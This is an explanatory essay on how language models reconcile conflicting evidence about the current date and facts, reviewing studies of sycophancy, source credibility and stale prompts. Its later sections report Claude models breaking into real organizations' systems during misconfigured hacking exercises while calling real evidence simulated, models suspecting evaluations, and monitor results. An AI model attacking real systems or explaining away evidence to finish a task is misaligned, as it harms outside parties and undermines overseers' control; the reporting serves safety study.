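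Seen this way, the assistant's sources hardly conflict. Its training data ended in 2024, someone wrote the prompt in March 2025, someone published the page in November 2026, and the user is writing in December 2026. All of these dates can be right, and the only mistake would be to read the date in the prompt as today's date. Stale prompts, stored knowledge and search indexes all tend to lag behind the present, so an average of their dates would be too early. The latest credible date is a better estimate, but it is still a minimum, because the present is usually somewhat later than the newest page.

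Computers already use this rule. A cheap device without a battery for its clock may start up with a date decades in the past. According to *systemd-timesyncd.service(8)*, the manual page for a program that sets the clock on many Linux machines, the system moves the clock forward to an "epoch", the earliest date it treats as plausible. Portay (2024), in *classes*, a proposed change to some related software, explains that this date is the latest of several stored timestamps, including the software's build date and the last change to a file that the clock program keeps. The device can then get the exact time from a time server.

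### Forged, misdated and future-dated pages

A rule that takes the latest date is easy to exploit, because one page dated 2041 would override every correctly dated page. Linux also has a safeguard against dates that are too late. Red Hat's *RHEL 9* describes a machine whose hardware clock read April 2039. Because this was more than 15 years after the software's build date of March 2024, the system reset the clock to the build date. A model's developer could set a tighter limit, since few people use a model 15 years after its release.

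A forger who stays within the limit is harder to stop, but it helps to require two independent sources and take the latest date that both support. If five unrelated sites have pages dated June 2024, March 2025, November 3, 2026, November 19, 2026 and January 2041, the result is November 19, 2026, because two pages support a date at least that late and only one supports anything later. A single forgery can't move the result past the date of the newest honest page.

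The date printed on a page is easier to fake than the content. But a photo of a hostage holding a newspaper is convincing because the family can buy the same paper, and a model whose training ended in 2024 can't check a 2026 headline against anything it remembers. It can check whether unrelated pages agree on details that nobody could have guessed, such as the score of the same match.

Many misdated pages do not affect this argument. A website redesign that gives an old visa rule a recent date can mislead a model about the visa, but the present is still no earlier than that date. The harmful mistakes are those that put a date later than the present, such as a mistyped year or a swapped day and month.

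Some pages have future dates for legitimate reasons. Magazines often print the next month's date on the cover, and a conference site may have "2027" in its title a year ahead. A model should therefore rely on publication timestamps and on events that a page reports as past.

### Why events are harder than dates

The date only moves forward, but a report of an event can be false, and a true report can become outdated. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention two falsehoods that had recently spread online, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. The United report was a genuine 2002 article that resurfaced in September 2008 without its original date. Investors took it for news, and the share price briefly collapsed. Though outdated, the article was still good evidence that the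 year was at least 2002.

A model can't resolve conflicting reports of an event just by choosing the newest page or the version that appears on the most pages. If an agency withdraws a story that ten outlets have reprinted, the agency's correction should outweigh all ten copies because it is later and comes from their original source.

A source whose updates are usually right can still be out of date. In a companion paper, *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) checked 12 sites that listed Manhattan restaurants every week from January to March 2009. They scored how many real changes each site recorded (coverage), how rarely its updates were wrong (exactness) and how soon it recorded a change (freshness). The *New York Times* listings scored 0.98 for exactness but 0.38 for freshness, a difference that a single reliability score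 would hide. Of 280 restaurants that had closed, the *Times* still listed 75 and Google Maps, which the researchers checked separately, listed 228. To answer a question about the present, a model needs to consider both how likely a page was to be right when it was written and how likely the fact is to have changed since.

If a certain kind of entry rule changes at random, about once every five years, a 20-month-old page has roughly a 72 percent chance of still being current.

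A lack of reports can also be evidence against a claim, but only if reports would be expected were the claim true. Suppose a user says that a prime minister resigned yesterday. If that were true, a search would find nothing perhaps 1 percent of the time. If it were false, the search would almost always find nothing. An empty search therefore lowers the odds of the claim by a factor of about 100. If the claim were instead about a village councillor, a search might find nothing 90 percent of the time even if it were true, so an empty result would have almost no weight. An empty search for a resignation ten minutes ago also has almost no weight, and neither does a model's failure to remember an event after its cutoff.

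### The case for a fixed ranking

An operator could avoid all of this with one line telling the model to believe the clock first, then the operator's date, then official pages, then other pages, then the user. Database engineers have long used rules like this. *Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009), a tutorial on merging records, lists some of them. A company might take a date of birth from the motor vehicle department and a chief executive's name from the securities regulator, use the most recent address, or refer a conflict to a person.

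Such rules take little computation, whereas checking sources for copying can make truth finding 10 to 100 times slower, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015). Rules are also easy to audit, because an engineer who investigates a wrong answer can see at once which source the rule favoured. They are harder to manipulate too. If a model weighs evidence, forgers have a reason to fabricate it, and a persuasive user may talk the model into a likelihood ratio that suits them. Since the ratios are mostly guesses, a model could justify almost any conclusion by adjusting them.

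These are good reasons to have rules, but not to fix a single ranking of sources. Dong and Naumann's examples vary by field, and the rule for addresses prefers the newest value regardless of its source. A ranking that gives "the operator's date" a single position treats a date read from a clock the same as one left in a forgotten template. It also takes no account of agreement between two moderately reliable sources. Ranking still involves guesswork, because an operator who ranks the prompt above any number of web pages is assuming, without stating a probability, that the prompt is almost never out of date. A ranking is also only as hard to manipulate as its top position, since anyone who can insert text there can override every other source.

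A developer can keep most of the advantages by doing the weighing in advance and writing down the result as a few rules. For example:

- Use a working clock if there is one.
- Otherwise, take the latest date that two independent, credible sources support, and treat it as a minimum.
- Ignore dates many years after the model's release.
- Keep using the operator's date to decide when restrictions end.

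Ordinary software could apply most of these rules to the dates in search results, and an engineer could trace every decision. With only one page from November 2026, the travel assistant would keep assuming it is March 2025 but would have a reason to search again, which fits odds of only 1.8 to 1. Once the user mentions December, two sources support a date in November 2026 or later, and the assistant can stop treating the old entry rules as current.

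## Whom do models believe when their sources conflict?

If a developer writes no rules for weighing sources, the model weighs them by habits it learned in training. Researchers measure these habits by asking a model a question, adding a claim that contradicts its answer, and varying who makes the claim. Some experiments use exam questions or invented people, and a few recent ones use dates and real events.

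### Stored knowledge, a user and a document

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about everyday common sense and one about school arithmetic. They asked each question in 13 versions. One version had no added claims, to show what the model would answer from stored knowledge. Four had a single claim, either right or wrong, from either a user or a document. The other eight had a claim from both, covering each combination of right and wrong claims in both orders.

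They then estimated how strongly each source affected the odds of a right answer. For stored knowledge, they compared questions the model got right unaided with those it got wrong. For the user and the document, they compared a correct claim with no claim. On the common-sense questions, GPT-4o's odds of being right were 70 times as high if it already knew the answer, 7.9 times as high after a correct claim from the user, and 10.5 times as high after one from the document. The reliance ratio is each factor's share of the total, so GPT-4o's ratio for stored knowledge was 79 percent (70 out of 88.4). The user's factor divided by the document's is 0.75, and a value below 1 means the document had more influence.

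| Model, on common-sense questions | Reliance on stored knowledge | User's influence relative to the document's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, pre-trained only | 38% | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 54% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B, pre-trained only | 49% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained, no reasoning | 31% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained, with reasoning | 34% | 0.51 |

The document had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, or 72 percent. The preference was usually mild, with an average ratio of about 0.9, and it depended on how the claim was worded. The average ratio was about 0.85 when the claim simply stated an answer. When GPT-4o had written the claim to suit the question, the ratio was 0.97 or higher, meaning the claim had almost the same effect whether it came from a user or a document.

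Post-training strengthened the preference for documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward models for relying on authoritative sources. Another possible explanation is that post-training includes many exercises in answering questions from a supplied text.

The reliance ratio covers only correct claims, so the researchers measured separately how well models resisted wrong ones. When a model's own answer was wrong, it adopted a correct claim 78 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the source and the question set. When its own answer was right, it kept that answer against a wrong claim only 31 to 41 percent of the time. The models therefore accepted right claims somewhat more often than wrong ones. They resisted wrong documents less than wrong users, so their preference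 for documents made them easier to mislead as well as to correct. When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects largely canceled out.

An operator can change this balance with a line in the system prompt. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3 8B, with reasoning on, to answer only from its own knowledge, it kept a right answer 57 percent of the time instead of 45 percent, and it accepted correct claims about as often as before. When they told it to rely only on the user, it kept a right answer 33 percent of the time. Telling a model to use only its own knowledge worked best on common sense and arithmetic, but it would be a poor choice for the travel assistant, whose knowledge ends in 2024.

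The GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are probably harder to mislead on questions this simple. The claims were also short and unsupported, whereas a real web page gives details that a model can check.

### How much the source's credibility matters

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took difficult exam questions that each model had answered correctly and used another model to pick the most plausible wrong answer. They then added a sentence endorsing that answer, attributing it to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

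The models followed wrong claims from every kind of source, but more often when the source seemed credible. A user's unsupported opinion swayed them somewhat more than a friend's opinion and much less than a textbook. A lookup tool's answer was especially persuasive, but most models were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had given that answer. A user can easily invent such a report, so a model that treats "my phone says it's June 2" like the output of a clock tool is easy to deceive.

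*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of false statements in several languages, found that models object less to a statement credited to a textbook than to one credited to a friend. It also found that models often mix a correction with words of agreement, which can keep the user from noticing the correction.

Shapira and colleagues also told models in the prompt that the source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and models followed it more often as the figure rose. That is a reasonable response to the stated record, even though the record was misleading and the source was always wrong in this test. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a 90 percent chance and the suggested answer 5 percent. If a source that is right 90 percent of the time picks the suggested answer, and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, the odds become 4.5 to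 1 in favor of the suggestion, so it makes sense for the model to switch.

In another test, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong answer. The researchers varied which source gave which answer and which statement came first, so that neither would affect the result. When models changed their original answer, they sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a wide margin.

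These results bear on the usual explanation of sycophancy, the tendency to give a user's claim more weight than its support warrants. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The usual explanation is that this training teaches models to please users. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is better understood as a failure of updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer in light of new information. The model correctly treats the user's opinion as evidence but gives it too much weight.

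To test this, the researchers told the models in some trials that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in others that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts stated that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. The models could distinguish the two conditions, because they answered questions about the difference. The researchers also added a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would see the reply.

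This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to their audience, but weaker evidence about how the behavior arose. A model that learned to agree with users because raters preferred agreement could keep doing so when no user is present.

### Resisting users and accepting corrections

If a model defers to users because it updates too readily, making it less deferential could also make it worse at accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested for this by including questions that a model had first answered wrongly and for which a user or a credible source then gave the right answer. These made up half of the questions in the comparison.

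Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78 percent, so by this measure Opus 5 is much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted the suggestion of a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool, in only 27 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. An operator who chose Opus 5 because it is less sycophantic might find that it also ignores credible sources.

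Neither model is clearly better on these figures. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, so a model that followed all of them would end with the same number of right answers as one that followed none. The percentages show how readily a model changes its answer, but a good model would change it only when the suggestion is right. Opus 5 may also have been more confident in its initial answers, which would make it less likely to change them no matter who made the suggestion.

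The researchers addressed this second point by comparing each model's behavior with and without system prompts that warned against deferring to the user. In two smaller models, they also adjusted the internal activity associated with sycophancy. The prompts mentioned only users, yet the models also followed credible sources less. The declines in deference to users and to credible sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four newer models and 0.90 for the smaller ones.

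### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

A further experiment examined the weights, or internal numbers, of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open-weight models that anyone can download. The researchers collected 512 examples of each model giving in to a user's unsupported opinion or doubt. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of those replies. They then excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, and zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated effect, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

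On new questions, Llama then gave in to users 38 percent of the time, down from 57 percent, and Qwen 29 percent, down from 51 percent. Both also gave in less under new kinds of pressure, such as a user disagreeing after seeing the answer. The models' general abilities changed little. Zeroing 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights had almost no effect on sycophancy.

Pruning also made the models less responsive to credible sources, although the examples used to choose which weights to remove included no such sources. When Llama had been wrong, a correct claim from a reliable source typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 before pruning and about 17 after. In both cases, a correct claim from the user had almost the same effect as one from a reliable source, so this older model barely distinguished between them to begin with.

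Shapira and colleagues then chose weights again, using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated that selection with fresh examples. The two behaviors therefore share some weights but not all, so a method might be able to reduce one without the other.

One simple prompt against sycophancy cut Llama's rate of giving in from 57 to 22 percent, more than pruning did, but it also lowered the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57 to 36 percent.

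Fine-tuning has worked better. Li and colleagues trained two small models on all 13 versions of their questions, so the training covered right claims, wrong claims and disagreements. For comparison, they trained the same models on the questions alone.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | Accepted a correct claim after a wrong answer | Accuracy when user and document disagreed |
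|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 18% | 92% | 60% |
| Questions alone | 31% | 88% | 66% |
| All 13 versions | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 25% | 86% | 60% |
| Questions alone | 38% | 79% | 65% |
| All 13 versions | 59% | 65% | 67% |

The training made both models better at telling right claims from wrong ones, but Qwen3 also accepted 27 percentage points fewer of the correct claims it needed, a drawback that Li and colleagues play down. The tradeoff is worthwhile for arithmetic, because the model can work out the answer and compare it with the claim. For an event after its training cutoff, the model has nothing in memory to compare the claim with, and the training might only make it reject more claims, whether or not they are correct.

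### How repetition changes the ranking

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from four families on facts about invented people, buildings and events, so that the models could not answer from memory. They showed each model two tables about the same subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. They first gave no sources, then credited each table to an invented government office, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how much the labels changed the model's probabilities. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders, because models often favor an answer because of its position.

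All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Most ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last, and 11 of the 13 placed both institutions above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, models clearly preferred one source but named the other as more credible when asked directly.

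The ranking no longer held when a weak source repeated its claim. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts, named together above one table | 6 points |

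In the first two cases, every model switched to preferring the social media claim. In the third, the models mostly kept preferring the government's claim. They should have done the reverse, since only a second account could add any evidence, but they responded mainly to seeing the text twice. Search results can therefore be particularly misleading when they include ten copies of a news agency's report, because the copies repeat the same text and look like separate sources.

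Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning did better. The researchers trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When the model compared a government table with a repeated table that had no source, the training and prompt together removed 79 percent of the effect of repetition and kept 73 percent of the original preference for the government. Removing copies from the search results first, as Metales and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem without training.

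Most of the models also chose an answer when they could have declined. When the tables had no sources, seven of the 13 gave the option "Can't be answered" less than 5 percent probability on average, although nothing in the tables showed which was right. The researchers measured only the probability of the next token, without letting the models reason first, and the models are older than those Shapira and colleagues tested. A current model that writes out its reasoning might notice the repetition.

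### Why exam questions are a limited guide to the news

Li et al. and Shapira et al. used questions whose answers don't change. A chemistry fact that a model learned in 2024 is almost certainly still true in 2026, so the model has good reason to trust its memory over a stranger's opinion. It has much less reason to do so about who is prime minister or what a visa costs. If Opus 5 ignored a news page as often as it ignored a textbook, it would be wrong about many recent events. The studies don't show that it would ignore news pages that often, because a model may treat questions about the present differently.

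Other researchers have tested parts of the travel assistant's situation, but none of the experiments below combines an outdated date from the operator, a correct date from the user and current search results.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's merger of its 63 provinces into 34 on July 1, 2025, which changed the name of the province that millions of people live in. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganization, 20 models gave the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses, which showed that they knew about the change. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 still mostly used the old provinces, giving only the new province for at most 11 percent of the addresses.

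The obvious remedy is to give the model the date. This worked much better in some places than in others.

| Where the model found the current date | Answers that gave only the old province |
|---|---|
| System prompt, no reasoning | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| Clock tool's result or an earlier message, no reasoning | 69–99% |
| "As of" and the date in the question, no reasoning | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
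| "As of" and the date in the question, with reasoning | 0% for seven of eight models |

The difference probably has little to do with whom the model trusts, because the date was the same and nothing contradicted it. "As of" makes the date part of the user's question, while a date in the system prompt is background that the model has to apply itself. Position also seems to matter, since moving the sentence "Today is ..." from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models. A model can have the right date and still not use it, as van Adrichem and colleagues also found when they measured verb tenses.

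An outdated date in the system prompt had a clearer effect on models that were otherwise up to date. On one set of 80 addresses, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province in 6 percent of its answers when it had no date. When the system prompt gave the date as January 1, 2025, every model tested, including Opus 5.5, did so in 80 to 100 percent of its answers. Most of the other models gave the old province whatever the date. The old province would have been correct on January 1, 2025, so Opus 5.5 was accepting the operator's date. An old date left in a prompt template could therefore make a model withhold something it knows.

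The comparison of positions was not planned in advance. It used 80 addresses and single runs, and it covers one reform in one language. Some questions also named districts that no longer exist, so a model might reasonably have answered for the time when those districts existed.

Models with a clock tool did not always use it. In Phan and Nguyen's test, five of six models without reasoning never called it unless told to. By contrast, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) found that agents whose reasoning was visible called a clock in 157 of 168 replies when they resumed a conversation after a break and the prompt gave no time. When the user's prompt gave the time, they called the clock in only 30 of 168. The requests in that study depended openly on how much time had passed, unlike a question about a Vietnamese address. A stated time seems to stop most agents from checking, which saves effort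 if the time is right but leaves the error undetected if it is wrong.

### When a search result brings its own date

Search results can correct a model's mistaken date, but they can also mislead a model that had the date right. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, gave search agents 320 questions in Chinese about things that change from day to day, such as the weather or tomorrow's concerts. At the time of each test, a program fetched the correct answer from the relevant website. The best agents got about 46 percent right. One recurring mistake was to treat a date from a search result as the current date, though most errors had other causes, such as relying on a snippet without opening the page.

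One question asked for the average temperature over the past three days in the city that hosted a certain summit in 2025. To answer it, an agent has to find that the summit was in Beijing, then look up the weather there for the three days before today. An agent that confuses today's date with the summit's might instead look up the three days before the summit. According to Phan and Nguyen, the agents had the current time in their system prompts, so an incidental date from a search displaced the operator's correct one. The agents seem to have lost track of which date was which, rather than weighing the two and preferring the page's.

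Labels on search results can cause similar confusion. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. Each version carried the date of its last edit and the date someone had collected it, but only the edit date showed which version was newer. The models had to name Harris's team on July 16, 2025, when the newer version was already available.

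The researchers then swapped only the collection dates. In one arrangement, the newer version had a collection date of July 16 and the older one July 17, and in the other the reverse. When the older version had the date in the question, the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points across 595 pages. The largest, Qwen2.5 72B, fell from 77 to 28 percent. Telling the models not to choose by collection date left most of the loss in place.

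The same swap only slightly affected two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and letting Qwen3.5 reason reduced its loss from 30 points to 11. So this weakness seems to shrink as models improve. Developers who use smaller models to save money can avoid it by leaving the collection date out of the prompt.

### When a user challenges the system prompt

An operator can also put facts other than the date in a system prompt, such as a price or a recent event, and a user may dispute them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to treat any statement in its system prompt as its own knowledge, because safety researchers sometimes need to test how a model behaves when it believes something false. They counted a test as a success only if the model acted on the statement without mentioning the prompt.

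An unmodified Qwen3 8B did this just 9 percent of the time on simple questions. It often went along with a false statement but almost always said where the statement came from. Fine-tuning it on documents about thousands of invented facts, with a prompt stating the fact before each document, raised the figure to 86 percent for facts it hadn't seen in training. Statements about events after the model's cutoff were harder to implant. Even the trained models had no memory of such events, so they tended to credit the prompt.

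For an ordinary product, the unmodified model's behavior is better. If an assistant tells a customer that the fee is 80 dollars according to the information it was given, the customer knows the figure may need checking. If the model presented the same figure as common knowledge, the customer couldn't tell where a mistake came from.

The model's acceptance was also weak. In one test, a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The trained models kept to the statement more often than the unmodified one, but less often than models trained specifically on that statement. These statements were false, so giving them up was right. But the user had offered no evidence, and a small model might abandon a true statement about last week's events just as easily.

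## Why have models rejected the correct date despite good evidence?

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 took the year to be 2024 and treated genuine evidence to the contrary as forged. This is the opposite fault to that of a small model that drops a true statement as soon as a user objects. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also got the year wrong in 2023, as The Verge's *OpenAI's Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI* recalls, but the Gemini case is more informative because users could read some of the model's reasoning.

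### An argument over the year

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, he told the model that the date was November 17, 2025. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, replied that he was trying to trick it. Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. It also dismissed real Wikipedia entries.

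Karpathy eventually noticed that the model's Google Search tool was turned off. Once it was on, the model looked up the headlines and confirmed them, including Warren Buffett's last big investment before retirement and a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologized for doubting Karpathy.

The search returned much the same kind of material Karpathy had already supplied, so the model seems to have changed its answer because of where the material came from. It had some reason to trust the search more, since a user can forge a screenshot but can't easily control a search tool. But it wrongly treated the possibility of forgery as proof, and then found signs of forgery in genuine pictures. Karpathy also suspected that this early version had an outdated system prompt. If so, the model had an old date from its maker as well as old knowledge, and the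 two would have seemed to confirm each other.

Gemini 3 also doubted the date after its release, and an outdated prompt can't explain those cases. The writer of an AI newsletter asked it to edit an issue on recent events, with a system prompt that gave the correct date, November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model assumed the real year was 2023 or 2024, took the newsletter for fiction set in 2025, and treated GPT-5 as an invented product. It returned its edits without mentioning any of this. In February 2026, another user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model gave the right name, but its reasoning showed that it had suspected the news pages dated 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality.

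These are individual reports, and the answers were mostly sound, so the doubts often wasted only time and tokens. The doubts matter more when a user asks for news. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered presenting a forecast as current news, because it was treating the operator's date as fiction when the operator had meant it as fact. A reader of that forecast couldn't have told which events the model had found and which it had made up.

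### How a suspicion of forgery absorbs evidence

Bayes' rule shows how more evidence can leave a model just as wrong. Suppose a user tells a model whose knowledge ends in 2024 that it is November 2025. The model gives a 1 percent chance that the user is right, 4 percent that the user is trying to trick it, and 95 percent that the user mistyped the year. The user then produces a news article from November 2025, which rules out a typo. The odds of a trick against the user being right are still 4 to 1, so the model now puts the chance of a trick at 80 percent, up from 4 percent, even though the article is genuine.

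A second article doesn't help. If a trickster would supply one as readily as an honest user would, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds are still 1 to 4 after twenty articles. The model can even treat the articles' quality as a sign of an elaborate trick.

Only evidence that a trickster would have trouble producing can change the odds. If one trickster in 50 could also control the model's search results, a search that confirms the date multiplies the odds by 50, to 12.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. This is roughly what happened when Karpathy turned on the search tool.

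A model that suspects a test is harder to persuade, because the people who run a test can also write the search results. In one of the February examples, Gemini decided that its results were almost certainly simulated and took the date in its prompt as further support. Each new result then has a likelihood ratio near 1 again, so it barely changes what the model believes. The model can still check whether unrelated sites agree on small details, which would be very hard for a tester to fake for every search the model might run. Before it searches, the model should also decide which result would count against its suspicion, because otherwise it can explain away any result.

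### What might have caused the disbelief

Gemini's training cutoff explains why it initially assumed it was 2024, but not why it stuck to that year so firmly. The largest Qwen3.5 model that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, by contrast, named whatever year its system prompt gave.

Overconfidence may have contributed. When Gemini 3 Pro didn't give the right answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time and declined to answer the rest of the time. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer in 51 percent of such cases. A model that rarely says it doesn't know may treat an event it has no record of as one that didn't happen.

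Training against manipulation may also be a cause. Developers train models to resist users who try to deceive them and web pages that contain planted instructions, and a model could learn to see deception where there is none. The model's accusations against Karpathy fit this explanation, but they are nearly all the evidence for it. Training against planted instructions should also make a model especially wary of web pages, yet Karpathy's model accepted the date after reading some.

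There is more support for the idea that training on test scenarios taught the model to suspect a test. Gemini's reasoning explicitly mentioned that it might be in one. When the newsletter's author gave it a casual coding task and asked how likely it was that this was an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10 to 65 percent. Much of a model's training takes place in artificial settings, with mock websites and invented companies, so during training it is usually correct to guess that a situation is artificial. Most conversations after release are real, but the model may continue to make the same guess. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at telling when they are in an evaluation. They could still raise many false alarms, because a model that always suspects a test will also identify every real one.

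*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts in training on the grounds that a website was only a mock-up. This happened in about 0.025 percent of training episodes that used rewards. The websites were mock-ups, and Anthropic suggests that such training may bias a model toward assuming a simulation whenever it is unsure. However, on the tasks where this excuse was most common, its rate fell from 0.65 to 0.14 percent during training, so the rewards don't seem to have strengthened the habit. Anthropic found no single root cause.

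Claude models have also treated a correct date as a sign that their environment was fake. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, the prompt gave the date as August 1, 2026, and a model reasoned that on the real internet, "in reality (2025)", security certificates would have 2025 dates. The setting was simulated, but in 2026, a 2026 date was not evidence of that. An unreleased research model that was connected to the real internet considered whether the true date was something other than June 2026 and its surroundings were a sealed, "future-dated" replica.

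### When the prompt was wrong and the evidence was right

The research model's mistake was more understandable than Gemini's, because its prompt was false. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In some of these, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude models then broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026, after a review of 141,006 test runs, and added a fourth in September.

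The false statement came from the people running the test and was about the setting, not the date. These models kept believing it, whereas Gemini had rejected a true statement in its prompt. A rule that a model must always believe its prompt would have corrected how Gemini treated the newsletter, but it would have given Claude even more reason to ignore what it found.

Of the models in the four incidents, only Mythos 5 and the research model described the real internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that outsiders' machines were part of the exercise, but it never called its surroundings simulated.

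To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read only 1 percent that way. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copies had to answer the question and the original did not. The research model allows a fairer comparison because it spent part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. During that stretch, it read 31 percent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy.

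Like Gemini, Mythos 5 treated evidence that its environment was real as evidence that the simulation was good. When it found many real web domains, it concluded that the simulated internet was "very elaborate". When security companies' scanners examined software it had published, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it considered this explanation too simple. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added evidence that the connection was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, the same as before. Adding a line that said outright that the machine was on the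 public internet and was not a replica stopped the model from using the original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

These results suggest that the disbelief was partly a justification for finishing the task. If so, removing the model's reason to dismiss the evidence may help more than adding evidence. When the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns in every replay that started when it lost its original target. In replays that started later, after it had begun to debate whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns in only 40 percent. Gemini had no comparable task to finish when Karpathy told it the date, so this remedy may not work in disputes about the year.

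It also helps to have another reader check the evidence without seeing the model's reasoning. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor based on another Claude model. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50 percent when researchers removed that reasoning. A developer could likewise show disputed news articles to a fresh copy of a model, without the earlier argument. The copy might start with the same doubts, though, because it would have the same training cutoff.

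### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic has since tested its models in two kinds of simulated exercise. The first used 12 scenarios that tempt a model to explain away evidence or rules. Each scenario ran five times, and a grading model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The second recreated the misconfigured exercises, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system.

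| Model | Median score for biased reasoning | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models, reason much better, but Opus 4.7 did harm less often than either of them, so less biased reasoning doesn't guarantee safer actions. The two newest models did severe harm only in runs where they had described the setting as simulated. It was in fact simulated, so it's hard to know how they would act if they mistook a real setting for a simulated one.

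Another test avoids this problem by using transcripts of the real incidents. The researchers cut off the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts just before a harmful step and asked various models whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65 percent of the time on one transcript and 79 percent on the other. Mythos 5 did so no more than about 22 percent of the time on either.

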